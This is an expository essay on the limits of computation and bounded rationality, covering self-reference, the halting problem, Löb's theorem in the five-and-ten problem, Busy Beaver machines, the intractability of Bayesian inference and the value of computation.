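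This is a strong objection to impossible worlds as a description of ignorance. If Schwarz had given some probability to an impossible situation in which his move was safe, we could ask what made it safe there. Perhaps the bishop couldn't reach the square, or was no threat once it did, but he believed neither. Skipper and Bjerring could answer that their worlds are only lists of sentences for tracking which inferences he has made, and that nobody needs to imagine them. That protects the formal model, but then only the number of steps explains why he missed the checkmate.

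Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising but still too crude. A chess player can often combine two or three relevant facts and act on them, and fails only when there are seven or eight. But he should fail even with two if each fact is in its own compartment, and succeed even with eight if they are all in the same one. The second problem arises in Elga and Rayo's model, because each row of their table covers every consequence of the non-linguistic information in it. A row that contains the rules of chess and the position on the board therefore contains the fact that the move allows mate in two.

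Critics of fragmentation argue instead that the limit is in processing. An agent may have a single, consistent store of information and still be unable to use much of it, because the mechanisms that work on the store are slow or can handle only a little at a time. For example, a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n is slow when n is large, even though nothing in it is in a separate compartment. On this view, a chess player can combine three facts but not eight for the same reason that she can multiply small numbers in her head but not large ones. These critics expect an agent to make good use of the mechanisms it has, but they do not assume that it knows every consequence of the information it stores.

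A theory of processing has to describe mechanisms, so it loses the generality of Bayesian theory, which applies to people, animals and machines alike because it makes no assumptions about how they store information. Defenders of a theory of processing can reply that how an agent stores information affects what it can do with it. Schwarz accepts this, and mentions that retrieval can fail because information is in the wrong format or poorly indexed. He would still like a model that does not assume a particular architecture, such as storage as sentences. He is not sure that one exists, because the failures may depend on details of each agent that no simple general rule can capture.

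## Proofs about what a program can work out about itself

Some limits on processing apply to every program, however it stores its information. Mathematicians have been proving such limits since the 1930s. The limits hold even when a program has its own source code, which it can easily get.

### Getting a copy of one's own code

At first it seems that no program could contain its own full text. If it printed a stored copy of itself, that copy would have to include a stored copy, and so on without end. The solution is to use one piece of text twice, as in this English instruction:

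> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys it writes out the whole instruction. Programmers call a program that prints itself a quine. In the programming language Python, this line is a quine:

`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The line stores a template under the name s. It then prints the template, replacing %r with the template's own text in quotation marks. The output is the same 41 characters as the line itself.

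In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version, the recursion theorem. Take any computable task f that needs the text of a program and an input x. The theorem states that some program e performs f on its own text and whatever input it receives. The construction has three steps:

1. For any program p that expects two inputs, let copy(p) be the program that takes one input x and runs p on the pair (p, x). Turning p into copy(p) takes only a little text editing.
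2. Write a program q that, given p and x, produces the text of copy(p) and then performs f on that text and x.
3. Let e be copy(q). On input x, e runs q on (q, x), which performs f on copy(q) and x. But copy(q) is e.

A programmer can therefore write "obtain my own source code" as a step in any program. This step takes little computation, and the amount grows roughly in proportion to the length of the code.

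Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent could not hold a fully detailed model of its environment, since the model would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself. This doesn't contradict Kleene, because a program's text stays the same while the program runs, whereas a complete record of its memory at each moment would have to include the record itself.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

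A program can have its own source code without knowing what that code will do. One of the simplest questions about a program is whether it ever stops, since some programs repeat the same steps forever. Running a program can show that it stops, but one that is still running after a year might stop later or might run forever.

The halting problem is to find one method that answers correctly for every program and every input. Alan Turing's work of 1936 showed that there is no such method, and the recursion theorem makes the proof short:

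1. Suppose a program H always gives the right answer.
2. Write a program D that obtains its own text and runs H to find out whether D stops on its present input.
3. If H answers "stops", D enters an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
4. H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to almost every question about behaviour. Rice's theorem covers properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, such as "outputs 'yes' for at least one input". If some programs have the property and others lack it, no method can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. The proof again uses a program that does the opposite of what a method predicts. Suppose R is such a method, program A has the property and program B lacks it. We can then write a program P that obtains its own text and runs R on it.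 P behaves like B if R outputs that P has the property, and like A if R outputs that P lacks it, so R is wrong about P.

The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines. It also does not cover whether a program stops within a thousand steps, which anyone can find out by running it for that many steps.

These theorems are also about methods that work for all programs. For a single program and input, the right answer is either "stops" or "runs forever", so a trivial program that always prints one of these is correct. It can still be hard to know which one.

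Real computers have limited memory, which weakens the result further. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2<sup>n</sup> possible states, and if it ever returns to an earlier state without new input, it will repeat forever. A larger computer could in principle watch for a repeat and determine whether the machine will run forever. But a kilobyte of memory has about 10<sup>2,466</sup> possible states, so for a real machine the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

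### A predictor with a deadline

A version of the same argument with a time limit needs neither endless loops nor unlimited memory. Suppose a predictor P takes the text of any program that outputs 0 or 1, and predicts the output within t steps. Then write a contrary program C:

1. C obtains its own text, which takes c steps.
2. C runs P on that text, which takes at most t steps.
3. C outputs 1 if P predicted 0, and 0 if P predicted 1.

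C finishes after about t + c steps, and P's prediction about C is wrong. If t is a billion and C's text is 100,000 characters long, c might be a few hundred thousand. C then takes less than 0.1% longer to run than P.

A predictor that is allowed 2t steps can predict C by running it and reporting what it does. But someone can write another contrary program for this slower predictor, so every predictor with a time limit fails on some programs.

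P could avoid the mistake by declining to answer, but then it has made no prediction. It could also answer at random. If P answers 1 with probability q, and C runs its own copy of P with independent random choices, then P's answer matches C's output with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1/2. P does better if it may state a probability. C can still output whichever answer P assigns the lower probability, but if P assigns 1/2 to each, neither is lower.

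For self-prediction, P is part of the agent. An agent that always does the opposite of what it predicts will never predict itself correctly, but an agent built to do whatever it predicts will always be right. So the proof rules out a fast predictor that works for every agent, but allows some agents to predict themselves perfectly. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if you always do the opposite of any prediction you hear, nobody else can both predict you accurately and tell you the prediction. They add that if you sometimes act as predicted, a predictor can influence you by choosing which prediction to share.

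In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used the same kind of argument to prove that programs with more time can solve more problems. The modern form of their time hierarchy theorem compares two time limits, f(n) and g(n), for inputs of length n. If g(n) grows faster than f(n) × log f(n), and g is easy to compute, then some yes-or-no problem is solvable within time g but not within time f. For example, a program can solve some problems in about n³ steps that no program can solve in about n² steps. The proof uses the problem of running a program on its own text for a limited time and reversing its answer. The factor of log f(n) allows for the extra time one program needs to simulate all the others. C doesn't need this extra time because the predictor it runs is already part of its code.

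### Lloyd's deciders

In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd used these results to explain why people feel that their decisions are free. He assumes that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate the laws of physics. It can then simulate any decider, his term for anything that makes decisions. A decider d receives a description k of a yes-or-no problem and either outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no, or never answers.

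In the version with a time limit, d has T(|d| + |k|) steps to answer, where |d| and |k| are the lengths of the two descriptions in bits and T is an increasing function. If d doesn't answer in time, the result counts as "no". Lloyd's example is a dog that must fight if it has not decided to flee in time.

Imagine a table with a row for each decider and a column for each problem, numbered so that decider 7 also has a problem 7. Define g as the decider that answers each problem k with the opposite of decider k's answer. If a general method could work out any entry within the time limit, g could use it and would have a row in the table. But in the column with its own number, g's answer would have to be the opposite of itself. Lloyd draws four conclusions:

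- (a) No general technique can determine whether a decider will reach a decision at all.
- (b) If deciders have a time limit, any general technique for determining their decisions must sometimes take longer than the decider does.
- (c) A decider that can simulate any computer, including herself, cannot answer every question about her future behaviour.
- (d) If such a decider has a time limit, simulating her decision process takes her longer than going through it.

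The word "sometimes" in (b) matters because the argument finds, for each method, at least one decision that the method cannot predict in time. It does not show whether a typical decision can be predicted in time. Lloyd goes further and writes that anyone predicting a decision must, on average, do at least as much computing as the decider. This does not hold in every case. If a decider counts to a trillion and then says yes, anyone who reads her code can predict the answer at once. Conclusion (d) is plausible for a step-by-step simulation, but there are other ways to predict.

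Lloyd himself provides a counterexample. For years he and his wife had lunch at Josie's in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew what he would order. She knew from remembering his previous lunches, not from simulating his brain, and he could have predicted his order the same way.

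The test in Lloyd's title consists of four questions that a decider asks herself. Am I a decider? Do I decide by reasoning that a computer could simulate? Can I simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders? Can I predict my decisions beforehand? According to Lloyd, someone who answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe she has free will, and someone who answers yes to all four is lying. His theorems support the claim that she is lying only if the last question is about all of her decisions, because a regular customer at a restaurant, for example, could honestly say that she can predict many of hers.

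### Programs with and without shortcuts

Contrary programs exist only because someone designed them to defeat a predictor, and most programs are not like this. Lloyd cites Cristian Calude and Michael Stay, who found that short programs that run for a very long time before stopping are, in a certain sense, rare. Programmers can also avoid the halting problem by using a language that fixes each loop's maximum number of repetitions before the loop starts. All programs in such a language stop, although some take far too long to be useful.

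Stephen Wolfram has proposed that many simple systems are hard to predict even though nobody designed them to be. He calls a system computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after n steps much faster than going through the steps. His best-known examples are rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own current colour and the colours of its two neighbours.

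Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. If the first row has a single black cell, the rule produces the pattern of odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, which gives a shortcut for finding a cell's colour. With the rows and the places in each row of the triangle numbered from 0, the cell at place k in row n is black exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k lines up with a 1 in the binary form of n. Finding the colour of a cell in row one trillion therefore only requires comparing 40 binary digits.

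Under Rule 30, a cell becomes black if exactly one of these is true: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black. The rule is simple, but the middle column looks random. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth cell of that column must take at least about n steps. Rule 30's irreducibility is therefore a conjecture, and failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that there is none. For example, mathematicians did not expect anyone to calculate a distant binary digit of pi without the earlier ones, until a formula from 1996 made it possible.

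Irreducibility is also different from chaos, in which small errors in measuring a system's starting state grow exponentially. If errors grow in proportion to e<sup>λt</sup>, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends an accurate forecast by only about 6.9/λ units of time. This limit does not apply to a program whose starting state is known exactly. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, discusses both irreducibility and chaos as limits on what agents can predict, and argues that an agent cannot in general compute how far ahead its own predictions will remain accurate. Ganguly only sketches this argument and asserts a connection to the halting problem without constructing one, so the argument adds little to the proofs above.

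### Five dollars or ten

Suppose computing cost nothing. A perfect Bayesian could then find every shortcut and run every program, but self-reference would still cause trouble.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe an offer with two options, A and B. A always pays 1/2. B pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this decision, chooses A, and otherwise pays 0. If the agent knows it will choose A, B is worth 1 and it should choose B. If it knows it will choose B, B is worth 0 and it should choose A. So no agent can both know what it will choose and choose the better option. The offer exists only to exploit the agent, and Oesterheld and colleagues call it extreme and unrealistic. But they note that games between players who reason about each other have the same features, especially if the players are programs that know each other's code.

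The choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill involves no opponent. An agent that is certain it will take the ten has to divide 0 by 0 to find out what the five would be worth. One might hope to avoid this by using proofs instead of probabilities, and Demski and Garrabrant show how that can fail. Their agent has its own code and the code of its world, which pays the agent whatever it takes. It follows this procedure:

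1. Spend a fixed time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y".
2. If a proof turns up in which x is larger than y, take the five.
3. Otherwise take the ten.

If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the five, even though the ten is worth more. The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955: if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0".

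1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five, because 5 is larger than 0.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this from its own code.
5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.

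The statement the agent proved, "if I take the ten, I get 0", is true in the logician's sense because the agent does not take the ten. But the agent needed to know how much it would get if it did take the ten, and the logician's "if" does not express that. Extra thinking time doesn't help, because the agent finds the misleading proof only when it searches for long enough.

The agent could instead look for short proofs first and act on the first one it finds. In this example it would take the ten, since it is very easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But the misleading proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the world becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated world the agent may find one of them first.

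Another idea is to make the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, for instance because its hardware might fail. Then no option has probability 0, but the agent's estimates of what an option would lead to can still be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly, because an agent with damaged circuits would also do many other harmful things. It may therefore keep going left without having learned anything about the path on the right.

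Forcing the agent to try each option occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, gives it real experience to learn from. This works in many cases, but a random act can have a different result from a habit. Suppose an employer can read the code of someone applying to be a security guard. The employer may overlook a tiny random chance of theft but would reject an applicant whose code includes a plan to steal. An applicant who learned only from random thefts would underestimate how much the plan would hurt her chances of being hired.

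Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, assumes that the agent is unsure of its own decision. He splits the agent into a part that forms beliefs, Emma, and a part that chooses, Dan. He requires Emma to give every option a probability above 0, which removes the division by zero. He proves that for any n there is a problem with n options in which Emma must give a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to Dan making a choice she considers bad.

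Suppose Dan has to choose one of four boxes, and Emma gives him probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of choosing each. A predictor that knows these probabilities puts the prize in the first box whose probability is 1/4 or less, which is the third. Emma can work this out, so she knows where the prize is and gives Dan a 0.8 chance of missing it. If she plans to tell him and expects him to listen, her probability for the third box rises above 1/4, and the predictor puts the prize somewhere else. Hoang concludes that no decision procedure can guarantee always choosing what one's own beliefs recommend. The theorem requires a predictor that knows Emma's beliefs, but it holds however much computing power she has.

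People take the ten dollars without these difficulties. They might think "I'd have to be blind to take the five", but they still see that taking it would leave them with less money. Demski and Garrabrant say they do not know what people do that the formal agents don't.

### Busy Beaver machines

Computation can also be hard without self-reference, even for programs that fit on one line. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented a game about very small Turing machines. Each machine has a tape of cells, all containing 0 at the start, and a head that is always in one of n states. At each step, the state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and what state it enters. Radó asked for S(n), the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take before stopping, ignoring those that never stop.

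Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, give the complete code of the five-state winner:

`1RB1LC_1RC1RB_1RD0LE_1LA1LD_---0LA`

The five groups belong to states A to E. In each group, the first three characters are the instruction for reading a 0, and the last three are the instruction for reading a 1. "1RB" means "write 1, move right, enter state B", and the dashes mean "stop". The machine starts in state A and writes four 1s in its first four steps. What it does after that is hard to see from the code. It stops after 47,176,870 steps, leaving 4,098 1s on the tape.

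A computer doing a billion steps a second can run this machine to the end in about a twentieth of a second. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found it in 1989. Six years earlier, the winning machine in a Dortmund competition for long-running five-state machines had taken 134,467 steps. It took until 2024 to prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping. That required showing that every five-state machine still running after 47,176,870 steps will run forever, which can't be shown just by running the machines for longer.

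There are about 16.7 trillion ways to write a five-state machine. Many differ only in the names of the states or in instructions the machine never reaches, which leaves 181,385,789 to examine. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev published a program that he said settled all but 43 of the machines, but its code, about 6,000 lines long, was undocumented, and others had trouble checking it. An online collaboration called bbchallenge began work in 2022. In 2024 an anonymous contributor known as mxdys completed the proof in Coq, software that checks every step of a formal argument.

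Most of the proof consists of methods that each work for a large family of machines. A typical method is to find a set of situations that includes the starting one, includes none where the machine stops, and has no step leading out of it. Finding such a set proves that the machine never stops, without anyone having to run it. One family of methods settled more than 99.87% of the machines that do not fall into simple loops. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps before it enters a repeating pattern. At a billion steps a second, reaching that pattern would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>35</sup> years. For another, Skelet #17, the formal proof is almost 7,000 lines long, although the machine's own code is as short as the winner's.

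The result is much easier to use than it was to find. A five-state machine that is still running after S(5) = 47,176,870 steps will never stop, so running it that long determines whether it halts. At a billion steps a second, this would settle all 181,385,789 machines in about 99 days at most. By the same reasoning, a program that computed S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem, so no such program can exist. People have since checked the five-state result in a second proof system, Lean. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that Marcelo Fornet used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate most of the proof, and that the translation was complete on 25 July 2026.

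Larger machines can encode famous problems. A 25-state machine can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and it stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A 748-state machine stops only if Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contradicts itself. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if set theory is consistent, it cannot prove the value of S(748).

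The six-state case is already far beyond the reach of direct simulation. Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* puts the 2022 record above a tower of 15 tens, each one the exponent of the one before. In June 2025 mxdys found a machine that runs for much longer, though its code is only 41 characters long. If N is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos, the machine takes more steps than the value of a tower of N twos. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that it is physically impossible to write such numbers out in standard notation.

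In May 2023 there were 1,458,704 six-state machines that nobody had settled. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, mxdys's list, which counts machines as one if the answer for one settles the other, was down to 608 by 30 October 2026. The list had 999 at the end of August, and BusyBeaverWiki attributes much of September's progress to AI solvers.

Some of the remaining machines may be very hard to settle. One of them, Antihydra, effectively starts with the number 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number x with 3x/2 and an odd number x with (3x − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra stops only if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turned up at random, the chance of this would be about 4.84 × 10<sup>−224,394,395</sup>. Blanchard and colleagues therefore expect Antihydra to run forever, but a proof seems difficult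 because the rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem.

A short, proven description of what a program does can still leave open whether the program ever stops. In October 2026 a Russian news report, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), described a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge had built on the AI model Gemini. The system studied 11 six-state machines that had no documented analysis, found rules that cover many steps at once, and proved the rules correct in Lean. The rules describe the machines exactly, but nobody yet knows whether any of the 11 ever stops.

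Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), made the same prediction about S(5) in 1990.

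## The cost of Bayesian updating and the choice of how much to compute

An exact Bayesian answer to a doctor's question about how probable a disease is, given a patient's symptoms, can take more computation than she could ever carry out. Her question involves no self-reference, and it is much more ordinary than predicting a six-state Turing machine or a program that does the opposite of every prediction.

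Suppose she keeps track of n statements, each true or false, such as whether the patient has flu and whether he has a fever. A complete set of beliefs gives a probability to every combination of true and false. There are 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, and their probabilities add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others and she needs 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 numbers. That is 7 for three statements, 1,073,741,823 for 30, and about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> for 300, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

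To condition on a fever, she deletes every combination without a fever and divides each remaining probability by the sum of those that remain. With 30 facts, a computer has to go through about half a billion entries, which takes about a second. No computer could store the table for 300 facts.

These figures are for beliefs that follow no pattern. If all 300 facts were independent, 300 numbers would be enough, but then the doctor could learn nothing about flu from finding a fever.

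### Bayesian networks and Cooper's proof

In practice, most facts depend directly on only a few others. A Bayesian network can therefore describe a large set of beliefs briefly. Each fact has arrows coming from its parents, the facts that directly influence it. It also has a table with its probability for each combination of its parents' values. If no fact has more than three parents, each table needs at most eight numbers, so 300 facts need at most 2,400. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of any complete combination of values for the facts.

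A network is like source code in that a short description determines a huge number of answers, and working out a particular answer can still take very long. Gregory Cooper proved this in 1990 using the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the letters in a formula makes the whole formula true. Take this formula:

(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z).

Cooper's proof turns any such formula into a network. In outline:

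1. For each letter, add a fact with no parents and a probability of 1/2.
2. For each bracket, add a fact whose parents are the letters in it. Its table contains a 1 where the bracket is true and a 0 where it is false.
3. Add further facts that join the brackets with "and", two at a time. Call the last one Y.

Every choice of values for the letters is equally probable, so P(Y) is the share of choices that make the formula true. In the example, y and z must both be true and x can be true or false, so P(Y) = 2/8. If we add the bracket (not y or not z), no choice makes the formula true and P(Y) = 0. So a method that quickly calculated P(Y) for every network would also quickly solve every satisfiability problem.

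Satisfiability is NP-hard when brackets may contain three letters, so a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, including finding the factors of a large number. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so Cooper's result depends on that belief. Shimony's *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994) proves that finding the most probable explanation of some evidence is also NP-hard, even under various restrictions on the shape of the network.

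The network in Cooper's proof is a small program with inputs x, y and z and output Y. Someone who knows the inputs can find the output in one pass through the tables. The task becomes hard when she doesn't know the inputs, or when she knows the output and wants to infer the inputs that produced it. Cryptographers want their functions to be hard to invert in this second way.

### Approximate answers

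The doctor only needs an estimate of P(Y). She could have a computer draw values for the facts without parents, use the tables to draw values for the rest, and repeat this many times. After 10,000 runs, the share of runs in which Y is true is within 0.01 of P(Y) about 95% of the time, however large the network is.

This works badly when she has observed something, because only the runs that match her observations count. If the patient's combination of symptoms has a probability of one in a billion, she needs about a billion runs to get one that she can use. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, if satisfiability has no fast solution, no other method avoids the problem in every network. Suppose a fast method could estimate any probability, given some evidence, with an error of less than 1/2. It would solve satisfiability as follows:

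1. Take Y as the evidence and estimate the probability of x.
2. If the estimate is 1/2 or more, the true probability is above 0, so the formula has a solution in which x is true. Set x to true. If the estimate is below 1/2, the true probability is below 1, so there is a solution in which x is false. Set x to false.
3. Add this value of x to the evidence and do the same for the next letter, until every letter has a value.
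4. Check whether these values make the formula true. If they don't, the formula has no solution.

Always answering "one half" requires no knowledge and gives an error of at most 1/2. So the theorem implies that no fast method can guarantee a smaller error for every network and every question.

The proof uses tables full of zeros and ones. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, state that the hardness result applies to networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. If a network has no such extreme probabilities and the reasoner has observed only a few facts, their randomised algorithm gives good estimates in polynomial time. A blog post from a Princeton research group, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that this algorithm works by sampling, and that for some other distributions, under standard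 assumptions, a computer can draw samples much faster than it can calculate the probabilities.

### Networks that are cheap to use

If each fact in a network depends only on the one before it, a reasoner can calculate the probability of the second fact from that of the first, then the third from the second, and so on. The work grows in proportion to the number of facts. Judea Pearl found a similar method for any network in which only one path connects any two facts, whichever way the arrows point. It is fast as long as no fact depends directly on many others.

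Many networks contain loops. Flu can cause both a fever and a cough, for instance, and each makes the patient more likely to stay at home, so two paths lead from flu to staying at home. Suermondt and Cooper, in *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets*, study one way to handle loops. The reasoner picks a set of facts that would break every loop if she knew their values. She then runs Pearl's method once for each combination of those values and averages the results, weighting each by the probability of its combination. Ten true-or-false facts require 1,024 runs, and 40 require about a trillion. They prove that finding the best set of facts is itself NP-hard, and they give a fast method that finds a small set but not always the best one.

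A more general measure is a network's treewidth, or how far it is from being a tree. Suppose we remove the facts one at a time, each time combining all the tables that include the fact being removed. If the largest combined table covers w + 1 facts, using the removal order that keeps that table smallest, the treewidth is w. Updating a network of n facts then takes roughly n × 2<sup>w+1</sup> steps. With 300 facts and a treewidth of 5, this is about 19,000 steps. With a treewidth of 50, it would take about 21 years at a billion steps a second.

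The hardness theorems are worst-case results, so they don't establish whether the networks people need, such as a particular hospital's, are hard or easy. Engineers regularly solve satisfiability problems from chip design with very many variables, for example, because their programs can exploit structure in those formulas.

### Whether approximation rescues the mind

Many cognitive scientists model human vision, language and learning as Bayesian inference. When critics object that the calculations are intractable, these scientists usually reply that the mind only approximates them.

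Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that this reply is not enough. Their example is the problem of finding the most probable explanation, in which a reasoner must find the most probable set of answers about which of her hypotheses are true, given her observations. This problem is NP-hard. It is also NP-hard to find a set of answers whose probability is close to the highest, or one whose probability given the observations is at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1.

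Modellers find this surprising because their sampling programs often run quickly and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that the programs do so only on some inputs, while the models are meant to cover all of them. They propose specifying which inputs the mind deals with and proving that the calculation is tractable for those. For example, if the relevant networks have a small treewidth, finding the exact most probable explanation is tractable. Without such a restriction on the inputs, approximation would not make the problem tractable.

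Stating a restriction also makes a model easier to test. If a model of how people infer each other's goals is tractable only when the person being observed has few goals at once, it predicts that observers will struggle to infer the goals of someone who has many.

It is also unclear what "approximates" means. Kwisthout (2015) points out that computer scientists normally require an approximate answer to have a value close to that of the best answer. An answer can meet this requirement and still be very different from the best one. If the most probable explanation of some symptoms has a probability of 0.30 and another has 0.29, a doctor who picks the second may give the wrong treatment even though the probabilities are close. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes?*, considers three interpretations of the claim that the mind approximates one computation by carrying out another, and finds problems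 with each.

The problems people face may well be among the easy ones, and a defender can argue that they must be, since people evidently cope with the world. But this is an empirical claim and needs its own evidence. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues describe how explanations on which people behave "as if" they were rational could meet a tractability requirement. The theorems therefore count against Bayesian models meant to work for every problem, but not against models restricted to a specified range of tractable problems.

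### What a calculation is worth

A calculation may not be worth doing even when a reasoner has the resources to do it. I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, in which an agent maximises expected utility without counting the time and effort spent thinking, from type II rationality, in which it counts them too.

The idea goes back to the theory of the value of information. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, credit Ronald Howard with that theory in 1966, and James Matheson and Good with independently applying it to computation in 1968. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a general method around 1990 and used it to control a program that plays the board game Othello. In its simplest form, the value of a computation c is

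VOC(c) = E[value of the best option after c] − value of the best option now − cost of c,

where E stands for the average over the results that c might have, weighted by their probability. The agent performs the computation with the highest value, and it stops thinking and acts when no computation has a positive value.

Suppose a bet pays a reasoner 10 for correctly saying whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even, and nothing otherwise. The reasoner can guess, use a quick method that is right 80% of the time, or calculate the digit exactly.

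| Method | Chance of being right | Expected payment | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 50% | 5 | 0 |
| Quick method | 80% | 8 | 3 |
| Exact calculation | 100% | 10 | 5 |

If her only alternative is guessing, she should pay up to 3 for the quick method or up to 5 for the exact calculation. If the quick method costs 1 and the exact calculation costs 4, she is left with 7 after the first or 6 after the second, so she should choose the quick method. If the exact calculation costs only 2, it leaves her with 8 and becomes the better choice. Once she has used the quick method, the exact calculation can add only 2 more.

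A perfect Bayesian already expects to win 10, so according to the theory it should never think. Similarly, standard decision theory implies that a coherent Watson should not look at Moriarty's note.

To apply the formula, the reasoner has to treat her calculation as an experiment and give each possible result a probability, such as 1/2 for "odd". If she plans to run random simulations, her uncertainty about the result is ordinary empirical uncertainty, which is the case Hay and colleagues mainly study. If she plans to calculate a digit, her uncertainty is logical and her probabilities are incoherent. The theory therefore gives a way to use logical uncertainty, but it needs the probabilities as inputs. In the example, the 80% might come from the quick method's record on other digits.

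### Planning several computations

The simple formula assumes that the agent will act after at most one more computation, so an agent who follows it can stop too early. Suppose the bet is instead about whether the sum of two remote digits is odd, and calculating each digit costs 1. After finding one digit, she still has a 50% chance of being right, so the first calculation has a value of −1 under the formula, and she should guess without calculating. But doing both calculations would raise her expected payment from 5 to 10 for a cost of 2.

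Russell and Wefald's full definition avoids this. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation c as the expected improvement from performing c and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. Finding the best sequence is a planning problem in which the states are the agent's possible beliefs, the moves are computations, and a final move stops the thinking and takes the best action. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which applies theories of human metacognition to language models, explains that planning ahead matters because the value of exploring one branch of a decision tree depends on which others the agent will explore later.

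The value of a computation also depends on the alternatives. Hay and colleagues give an example with three options. Option 1 is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, with each value equally probable. The agent can find out exactly what either option is worth, but each investigation subtracts 0.2 from the value it ends up with. If option 3 is worth 0, only option 1 is worth investigating. The agent would otherwise take option 2, which is worth 1 on average, and would still take it after learning that it was worth only 0.25. If option 3 is worth 1, the agent should investigate option 2 first, because it can take option 3 if option 2 turns out to be worth 0.25.

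Hay and colleagues also prove that if each computation costs c, the best plan uses, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by c. In the parity bet, perfect information is worth 5, so if each step costs 0.1, she should take at most 50 steps on average. On a particular occasion, the best plan can sometimes continue for much longer when the evidence keeps shifting between two options, and there may be no fixed maximum.

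### Computing how much to compute

Making such a plan takes computation too. Suppose an agent has to choose between an option that it knows succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. It can simulate the second option, but each simulation subtracts 0.001 from its utility. A result of Hay and colleagues implies that the best plan never uses more than 247 simulations. But to find that plan, the agent may have to consider every combination of success and failure counts that could arise, and there are 30,876 of them. If considering one takes about as much computation as a simulation, the planning takes much more computation than it is supposed to save.

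The agent could consider whether planning is worthwhile, but that also takes thought. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the resulting regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. At the lowest level, she chooses an amount. But she could first choose how to deliberate about the amount, and before that, how to choose a way of deliberating. Every level seems to leave out a decision that she could have made well or badly.

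One reply, which Barton Lipman developed in 1991, is to continue the series of levels to a mathematical limit that includes every choice about deliberation, and to call an action rational if it follows from the best option there. The series is usually too long for its levels to be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even with infinitely many numbers. Thorstad points out that a person with limited time is in a very different situation. Another reply is to look for a level above which further deliberation always leads to the same action, but such a level need not exist.

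Jon Elster suggested stopping at some level of deliberation and accepting an option that is good enough. Thorstad agrees that people should sometimes act without deliberating further, but he says a solution has to justify doing so. Someone who accepts a "good enough" option must also decide what counts as good enough and in what order to look at the options, and she could deliberate about both.

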